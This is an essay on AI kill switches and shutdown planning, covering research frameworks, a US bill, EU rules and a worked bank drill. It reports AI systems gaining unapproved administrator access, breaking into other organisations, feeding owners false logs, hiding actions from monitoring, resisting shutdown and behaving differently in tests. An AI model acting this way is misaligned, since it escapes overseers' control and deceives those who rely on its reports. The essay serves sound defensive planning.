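A model is also much less isolated once it is in use. 日本時事新聞 reports that when OpenAI's employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal Slack messages, source code and parts of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, on monitoring and on software that blocks dangerous requests. A utility that has connected an AI to its own systems is in a similar position, and its shutdown plan has to cover every connection.

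### Who holds each switch

An emergency stop at a refinery or chemical plant halts a process when conditions become dangerous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea to AI and describes several levels at which people could stop a system, from the chips it runs on to the networks through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the person or organisation with technical control of the switch, who may not be the developer.

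The size of the interruption can vary widely within a level. A network company could block one address or cut the connections between many addresses, and a data centre could disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader measures are more likely to disrupt other users.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, lists six escalating steps for shutting down an AI system. Cutting electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step.

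| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the AI and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has credentials that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on equipment the developer doesn't control |
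| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, and shared data centres | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

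Several of these difficulties arose in the July incident. OpenAI's staff didn't act on the June alert (step 1), had to remove 22 unexpected administrator accounts (step 2), and missed a version of the model (step 3). This happened even though the company had unusual expertise and control over its own research computers. Anthropic could not have carried out step 3 at the Pentagon.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials could not legally cut an AI's power quickly enough today. In two recent events, on-site generators or batteries kept data centres running when the centres lost their grid connection. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a model can run at more sites, and these are smaller and harder to find.

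Their main example is a moderately dangerous agent that a mid-sized company runs on a licensed model in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations and feeds its owner false logs, so the owner thinks everything is fine. The developer has no control over the machines. Cutting the power might help if investigators can find the building, but it probably won't if the agent can move to other computers faster than people can find it.

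Colgan and colleagues deal with stopping an AI wherever it is running. A bank or utility can take the more limited step of cutting its own connection to the AI and cancelling the accounts it gave the AI. This would protect its service from the AI's further instructions even if the developer couldn't stop the model elsewhere. It works only if the operator knows about every connection, which is a good reason to test it.

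CSET wants whoever orders a shutdown to establish where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them and how to verify the result. An operator could answer most of these questions in advance. The network operator with a misbehaving load-balancing AI might first remove its control over switches but keep its forecasts running for investigators. If that failed, it would disconnect the AI entirely and then call the supplier. A drill could include calling the supplier at 3am, since an out-of-date number can delay a halt.

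### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large AI companies to have a shutdown capability. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill, whose text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. CISA would write the rules on behalf of the Secretary of Homeland Security.

The law would apply to a company that operates an AI system developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Academic and other non-commercial services would be exempt. CISA would revise the definitions within 90 days of the law passing and then every year.

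These conditions would cover the largest AI developers and probably some cloud companies. They would not cover a bank or utility that only uses a model for its own work. The bill therefore regulates the organisations that can switch off the model, but not those that have to keep a service running without it.

The bill might also have failed to cover the model that did most of the damage in July, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The bill excludes structured testing from its definition of an incident, and it is unclear whether a test still counts as structured testing after the model has broken into another company.

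Within 90 days, CISA would have to require each company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

The power to suspend particular users would have been useful in June, when Anthropic cut off all users. Companies would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

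CISA would have to consider requiring a graduated response, which could start with slowing the model or disabling one ability. The response could also include moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. CISA would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This part of the bill is the most relevant to a bank or utility, but it is weak because CISA could consider a backup requirement and then leave it out. A developer also can't move a bank's payments to a backup system unless the bank has built one.

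### Orders, appeals and penalties

The government could order a shutdown after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident had occurred. Qualifying incidents include an AI interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. They also include loss of control, which the bill defines as an AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

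This last definition has no minimum level of harm. An AI that ignored an instruction in a power station's control room would qualify, which is reasonable, but so might a chatbot that persistently flattered its users. The bill limits the government mainly by requiring its action to be proportionate.

After an order, the company must preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance, for example through an audit or inspection. Preserving the model would help investigators work out when it went wrong. The bill sets no minimum notice for users, so a bank could learn of the order only when its AI stopped responding.

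The company has 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider, and the government has five days to answer, so a decision could take a week. The order stays in force during that time, and if the government doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The bill gives these rights only to the company that received the order, so a hospital or bank that lost its service could not appeal under it. Any organisation that depends on such a model should plan to run on its fallback for at least a week.

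Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue from its AI would owe that much in 25 days. Complying would probably cost a smaller company less than resisting, but this is less certain for a very large one.

The U.S. House of Representatives text requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but doesn't require them to rehearse using it. The audit comes only after a company has carried out an order, so the first complete test could be a real emergency. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it in September, which is a good argument for requiring rehearsals.

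CISA could recommend drills in the voluntary standards it would have to publish within 180 days, but a legal duty would be stronger. For example, once a year each company could cut off a small group of volunteer customers and time the halt, while those customers ran their services on fallbacks. This would test the developer and the operator together.

### California, the Senate and the EU

Feldgoise and colleagues point to other kill-switch proposals in S. 5417, a US Senate bill, and in an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September. The order's announced aims are to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Independent overseers would be well placed to check whether a switch works, but neither aim in itself requires anyone to test one.

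Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, already mentions a stop button. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate, ignore or reverse an output, or interrupt the system and let it "come to a halt in a safe state".

This wording is better than a requirement just to shut down, because it allows for cases where stopping is dangerous. But it refers to a safe state for the AI system, and the service may need something different. A load-balancing AI might halt safely by leaving every setting as it was. Those settings could work for ten minutes and then overload a cable when people come home and start cooking.

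Article 14 also covers fewer systems than its wording suggests. The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The Act's preamble describes such components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. An AI that the network can't run without may therefore fall outside the category, although removing it would cause the most disruption. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, but the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so a bank's payment-screening model would not normally count as high-risk.

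Other articles require providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, and require the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. None of these rules requires an operator to press the stop button on a working system and check whether the service continues. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

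### Should governments be able to order a shutdown?

Supporters of mandatory powers can argue that a developer may not want to stop a model that earns it money. Colgan and colleagues list commercial and legal concerns among the reasons a company might refuse, and add that a capable AI might deceive or persuade the people who would otherwise order a halt. An outside authority could be harder to influence. OpenAI did voluntarily pause its own work after July and again in September, but those pauses affected research, and suspending a product that customers pay for would be a harder decision.

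A government might also recognise an incident sooner by combining reports from several companies. Hugging Face and OpenAI spent days investigating parts of the same intrusion before they connected them. But the 15-day reporting deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act is too long to help much. OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement on 20 July, so a deadline counted from that date would have let it wait until 4 August, long after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

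The most serious objection is that a government could misuse the power. This is a realistic concern in the United States, given Judge Lin's finding of unlawful retaliation against Anthropic. The bill includes some protection, such as consultation with two other officials, a report to Congress and court review. But its vague definition of loss of control gives officials a lot of freedom, and a company could lose a week of business before getting any answer. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring evidence of serious harm, or a court's approval within a day or two. It could also require companies to build and test shutdown controls without giving the government the power to order their use.

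Others may worry about collateral outages, which the bill addresses with a graduated response and an instruction to consider critical infrastructure. But even a mild measure can cause trouble. If a bank's fraud model screens 1,000 payments a minute and the developer slows it to half speed, 30,000 payments will be waiting after an hour. Officials and developers are unlikely to know which customers have a fallback that could clear the queue; even the US health department had to ask its own staff what depended on Claude.

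This is a strong objection to shutting down a widely used model without warning, but it doesn't show that governments should never do so, because leaving a dangerous model running could cause more harm than the outage. It also shows that a shutdown power is much safer where banks and utilities have rehearsed working without the model. Colgan and colleagues make the related criticism that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

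A kill switch also can't reach every copy of a model. Thieves may have stolen it, another company may run it under licence, or its developer may have released it for anyone to download. An American order would do little about a copy in an uncooperative country. The switch could still cut a dangerous AI off from its developer's computers, which may supply most of its computing power, and give defenders time. It would do less against an agent that can quickly start running on other computers.

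A bank that wants to remove a model from its own service has to deal only with the copies that can reach its systems, so copies elsewhere are a smaller problem for it. It can rehearse the removal without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

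## A worked drill: taking a payment-screening AI out of a bank

The three kinds of exercise are easiest to compare on a single system. The example here is a bank that handles 600,000 payments a day. An AI from an outside supplier checks every payment for fraud before it leaves and holds 0.5% of them, or 3,000 a day, for staff to review. The bank and its figures are invented.

One night the bank halts the AI because someone may have tampered with it. The bank can fall back on the fixed rules it used before it bought the AI, such as holding any large first payment to a new recipient, or on the previous version of the supplier's model. Staff normally review 3,000 payments a day, and the bank can raise that to 5,000 by calling in extra people. The bank requires itself to decide every payment by the end of the next day, a limit much like an impact tolerance under the UK rules.

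### How the backlog grows

The older rules hold 3% of payments, or 18,000 a day. Staff review 5,000 a day, which leaves 13,000 at the end of day one. Even if staff take the oldest payments first, they will have reviewed only 10,000 of day one's 18,000 by the end of day two. The other 8,000 are late, so the bank has broken its limit on the first day's payments.

The previous model holds 1%, or 6,000 a day, so the backlog grows by only 1,000 a day. The bank stays within its limit for day n's payments as long as staff can review everything held up to then by the end of the following day:

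6,000 × n ≤ 5,000 × (n + 1)

This is true through day five. By the end of day six the model has held 36,000 payments, but staff can review only 35,000 by the end of day seven, so 1,000 of day six's payments are late.

| End of day | Older rules: unreviewed | Older rules: late | Previous model: unreviewed | Previous model: late |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 13,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 26,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
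| 6 | 78,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| 7 | 91,000 | 73,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |

If each reviewer checks 100 payments a day, the bank's 50 available reviewers can clear 5,000, so the backlog will grow if the fallback holds more than 0.83% of the 600,000 daily payments. The bank could loosen the older rules to meet that limit, but they would then miss more fraud, and the board should decide before an emergency how much more it would accept. The bank could also train more reviewers. It needs 60 in total for the previous model or 180 for the older rules. Training ten more people would make the previous model a workable fallback at modest expense, but the bank has to discover the shortage before it needs them.

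The backlog would also outlast the emergency. Suppose the permanent replacement is ready after 30 days, which is much faster than many exit plans would allow, and holds 3,000 payments a day, as the old AI did. Staff could then review 2,000 payments from the backlog each day. They would need 15 days to clear the 30,000 left by the previous model, but 195 days to clear the 390,000 left by the older rules. In practice, the bank would have released or refused payments in bulk long before then.

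### The tabletop exercise

Ten managers meet for four hours. They agree on who can order the halt, and the head of fraud says the bank would go back to the older rules. When someone asks whether staff could cope, the head of operations says they review 3,000 payments a day and can handle up to 5,000, which seems like enough.

The discussion will reveal the backlog only if someone knows how many payments the older rules would hold today. A figure recalled from memory could be badly out of date. If the bank handled 200,000 payments a day when it last used the rules, they would have held 6,000 of them. Managers who relied on that figure would expect a shortfall of 1,000 payments a day instead of 13,000.

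The exercise takes 40 hours of staff time and puts no customer at risk. But the managers may leave confident in a fallback that would fail within two days.

### The parallel run

In a parallel run, a kind of functional exercise, engineers send a copy of each day's payments to the older rules and the previous model while the AI keeps screening the real ones. Neither fallback can hold a real payment. By the first evening, the bank knows that the rules would have held 18,000 payments and the previous model 6,000. Both numbers are above 5,000, so the bank can tell that both fallbacks would eventually fail, without having to wait a week to see it happen.

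The bank also needs to check whether its team can do 5,000 reviews a day with the extra staff called in. The AI's own holds will still take up 3,000 of those, leaving 2,000 for the copied payments. Reviewers should check the copied payments without the AI's scores and notes, as the Plum Island crews had to work without readings they could trust. They may be much slower that way.

A parallel run can't show which other programs depend on the AI, because the AI is still running. Customers also won't phone during the run to ask where their money is. In a real removal, thousands might call, and the bank may have been counting on the same people to answer the phones and review the payments.

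Setting up and running the test might take four engineers two weeks, or 320 hours in total, plus the extra reviewers and computing. The test also carries small risks. The copied payments contain as much private information as the originals, and a mistake in the connections could let a fallback hold real payments.

### The live switchover

In a live switchover, the bank turns the AI off and lets a fallback screen the real payments. If payments arrive evenly over 24 hours, the older rules add about 540 to the backlog every hour, and staff would notice within a morning.

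With the previous model, the backlog grows by only about 40 payments an hour. At the end of a one-day test, staff would have 1,000 payments left over, all still within the limit, and the bank would record a pass. The bank would have to keep the AI off for seven days to see the limit broken. A live test is more realistic than a parallel run, but a short one with the wrong pass mark can be more misleading. A better pass mark would be finishing the day with no more unreviewed payments than at the start.

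The live test shows how customers react and reveals hidden dependencies, such as a program that uses the AI's score to decide how much a new customer may send. But a full day on the older rules would hold 15,000 more payments than usual, most of them probably genuine, and someone would lose money to any fraud that the AI would have caught but the rules miss.

| | Tabletop exercise | Parallel run | Live switchover |
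|---|---|---|---|
| Older rules' backlog | Only if someone knows the 3% | Visible on day one | Visible within hours |
| Previous model's backlog | Only if someone knows the 1% | Visible on day one, by comparing 6,000 with 5,000 | Easy to miss in a one-day test |
| Hidden dependencies | Only those that people remember | Mostly missed | Likely to appear |
| Main cost | 40 hours of managers' time | 320 hours of engineering, plus reviewers and computing | Extra reviewers, engineers on standby and 15,000 extra holds a day |
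| Main risk | False confidence | Leaked data or a wrong connection | Late payments, missed fraud or an outage |

### The case against live tests

Live tests can cause the outages they are meant to prevent. On Saturday 10 September 2016, ING Bank tested the fire suppression system at its data centre in Romania. The system puts out fires with a gas that does not chemically damage electronics, but the noise of the gas being released destroyed dozens of hard drives. A spokeswoman told Motherboard that the drill "went as designed, but we had collateral damage". Customers could not use debit cards or online banking from 1pm to 11pm, according to Motherboard's *A Loud Sound Just Shut Down a Bank's Data Center*. DatacenterDynamics' *Noise from fire drill breaks ING Bank data center* puts the number affected at more than one million.

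ING had a backup data centre nearby, but needed ten hours to move its services there. The drill revealed that weakness, but caused disruption that few banks would knowingly accept.

The harm at ING came from something that nobody had thought of as part of the test. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a similar experience with software. Engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies, and within minutes users inside and outside the company could not reach key systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to undo the change, but the procedure failed because they had never tried it in a test environment. They used another method that they had already tested, and restored access within an hour.

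Even a successful test can leave a system exposed while engineers fix the problems it revealed. Six days before the Google Cloud outage that disrupted British banks in October 2026, a routine generator test at the London site revealed a problem. To fix it, engineers opened a circuit breaker, which took one of the site's two power feeds out of use, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the GCP europe-west2-b outage*, a software engineer's reading of Google's incident report. An underground cable on the other feed then failed, and the backup generators did not start. The invented bank would run a similar risk if a drill showed that the older rules needed rewriting, because it would have one fewer fallback until they were rewritten.

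These cases are a good argument against switching off the bank's AI for all 600,000 payments as a first test. The resulting 8,000 late payments would probably also exceed the UK limit on how much disruption a scenario test may risk.

### How far small steps limit the harm

The usual advice is to make the change on a small part of the system first. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a settings change that disabled YouTube for 13 minutes. Google had pushed it everywhere at once, and thinks a gradual rollout could have curbed the outage before it spread worldwide.

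The bank could begin by putting 1% of its payments on the older rules for an hour. The rules would hold only seven or eight of those 250 payments, so the bank would learn almost nothing about the backlog. But before trying a larger test, it would find out whether the switch works and whether it can turn the AI back on. Google now requires thorough testing of its rollback procedures before it runs tests as large as the database one.

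Next, the bank could put 10% of its payments on the older rules for a day. The rules would hold 1,800, and the AI would hold 2,700 of the rest. The full team of reviewers can handle all 4,500, so the bank has to scale down the staff as well as the payments for the test to show a backlog. If it gives the test a tenth of its reviewing capacity, or 500 reviews, 1,300 payments will be left unreviewed at the end of the day, a tenth of the full backlog. The other reviewers have 1,800 reviews to spare and can clear those payments before any are late.

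By the same arithmetic, the bank could screen up to about 13% of its payments with the older rules, or two-thirds with the previous model, and still review every held payment the same day. It could therefore run a fairly large live test without making any payment late, though customers would still face extra holds and perhaps some fraud.

Small steps don't remove the risk. Google's database test was small and thoroughly reviewed, but it still disrupted key systems because so much depended on that database. A 1% test limits the harm only if the other 99% is separate. Small tests can also miss rare conditions. In another incident, Google had carefully tested a new feature on a small scale, but a later change combined it with an unusual setting and crashed much of the company's infrastructure. A bank that tests on a quiet mid-month Tuesday would similarly miss the month-end payroll payments.

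Google still prefers to cause failures deliberately, reasoning that they are better handled while its best engineers are watching than at 2am on a Saturday. This argument is persuasive for a bank too, once the parallel run has found the faults it can find at lower risk.

### Staff who have lost practice

The bank's limit of 5,000 reviews a day assumes that extra staff can do the work properly, but hurried recruits may not. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions by the end of 2021, many of them months old, according to its settlement with New York's financial regulator (NYDFS, *Consent Order*, 2023). The invented bank would have that many unreviewed payments after eight days on the older rules. Coinbase hired more than 1,000 contractors to clear its backlog. The legal publisher JD Supra reports that auditors examined a batch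 of about 73,000 alerts that contractors had cleared, and more than half failed the quality check.

If the regular staff had to redo half of the 2,000 reviews that extra people do each day, the bank would complete only 4,000 reviews a day. With the previous model, it would then break the limit on day three's payments instead of day six's.

The regular staff may also have got worse at working without the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the large intestine with a camera. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced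 it to 22.4% in the three months after.

The study covered 1,443 procedures, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the study was not randomised. The mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI and 27.2% after they lost it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant, though some of the inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase.

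The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If that also holds for payment reviewers, they would perform worst in the first days after a halt, when the bank has the most payments to review. This is only a guess based on medical studies, neither of which gave doctors six times their usual number of patients.

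Office workers can lose knowledge as well as practice. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish company that had automated part of its accounting with a program for over a decade. In 2015 the company replaced the program with a more general system. The accountants had forgotten how to do some of the calculations, and one accountant had never learned. They also did not know that some steps existed. Planners had left out one function as a "luxury feature", so a required accounting adjustment went undone for two years.

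The evidence comes from one company, and mainly from three people, but it concerns an actual removal, which is rare. The accountants recovered partly by copying the old program's forms, looking up its past results and paying its maker for advice. A bank that suspected tampering could not safely do any of these. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss of skill. So if a manager says at a tabletop exercise that "the team used to do this by hand", that is weak evidence that the team still can. A timed session with the copied payments would be much better evidence.

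### A substitute with the same blind spot

The previous model handles the volume far better than the older rules, but it is more likely to share the current model's faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

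Changing supplier therefore helps less than a bank might expect. In one case, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Using several copies of one model to check each other also helps little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

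*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such figures. Two models may fail on the same questions only because those questions are hard, so the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement the researchers expected from independent models. These studies also measured language models' wrong answers rather than a shared hidden aim, and many banks screen payments with other kinds of model.

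During the parallel run, the bank can measure how often the previous model and the older rules miss the same frauds as the current AI. Suppose it has records of 200 frauds that the current AI missed. If the previous model catches 10 of them and the older rules catch 60, the previous model is a poor check on its successor, however well it handles the volume. The bank might then use the previous model for most payments and apply the older rules to the largest ones, if it has enough reviewers for both. This test finds only the blind spots the bank already knows about. An attacker's trigger would be in the records only if someone had already found a fraud that used it.

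The London outage is a simple physical example of the same problem. The data centre had two controllers to start its generators, so that one could take over if the other failed. Both used identical logic, so when they detected voltage on the feed that engineers had disconnected, both wrongly treated the site as powered and left the generators off.

### Rechecking what the AI already approved

If someone tampered with the AI 30 days before the halt, it has screened 18 million payments since then, and the bank does not know which of the AI's approvals to trust. Running all those payments through the previous model would flag 180,000 for review. Staff can recheck 2,000 a day once the replacement is in service and they have cleared the backlog, so the review would take 90 days. The older rules would flag 540,000, which would take nine months.

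Thirty days is optimistic. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro Bank describes an ordinary automated system, installed in June 2016 to look for signs of money laundering. Because of a coding error, the system did not receive many transactions from customers who had opened and used an account on the same day. The bank discovered the error in April 2019 while testing an upgrade to another system, although junior staff had raised concerns about missing data in 2017 and 2018. By December 2020, this and other faults had left more than 60 million transactions, worth over £51 billion, unmonitored. Starling Bank took even longer to notice a fault. According to the FCA, which fined the bank, Starling learned in January 2023 that its software had been checking customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list since 2017.

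Metro Bank did not finish reviewing its past transactions until 2022. The review led to 153 new reports of suspicious activity and 43 notices closing customers' accounts. Those numbers are small beside 60 million transactions, but the bank needed the review to find these cases, and by then any criminals involved had had years to move the money.

The invented bank can rehearse this cheaply by rechecking one day of old payments with the previous model. That model would flag 6,000 payments, which would take the reviewers three days at 2,000 a day. If the bank secretly adds known frauds to the batch, it will also learn how many the reviewers catch. None of the three drills would include this recheck unless the organisers added it, because each drill starts when the AI stops.

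### Listing the AI's access

Suppose the bank's AI is an agent that can read customer records, place and release holds, write notes in case files and freeze customers' accounts. Different teams may have granted these permissions, using separate logins or keys. If staff cancel only the agent's permission to place and release holds, whoever controls it can still freeze accounts.

The bank therefore needs a list of everything the agent can access, who can cancel each permission and what else would stop working if they did. It should compare the list with a month of logs, because the agent may have gained access that nobody approved, as OpenAI's models did in July. The Finnish accountants' experience suggests that the bank should also list the tasks the agent performs, including any that staff have never done themselves.

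Managers can draw up both lists at the tabletop exercise, but they need to try the cancellations on a realistic copy of the bank's systems, and then on the live systems for a small share of payments. Models can recognise tests, so an agent's good behaviour in a drill is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real removal. Even for ordinary software, Google's *Testing for Reliability* warns that passing tests doesn't necessarily prove a system reliable, though failing them generally proves it unreliable.

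The bank should cancel the agent's access in ways that work whether or not the agent cooperates. In the drill, staff could have 30 minutes to cancel every permission on the list. A colleague who took no part would then try each key to see whether it still works.
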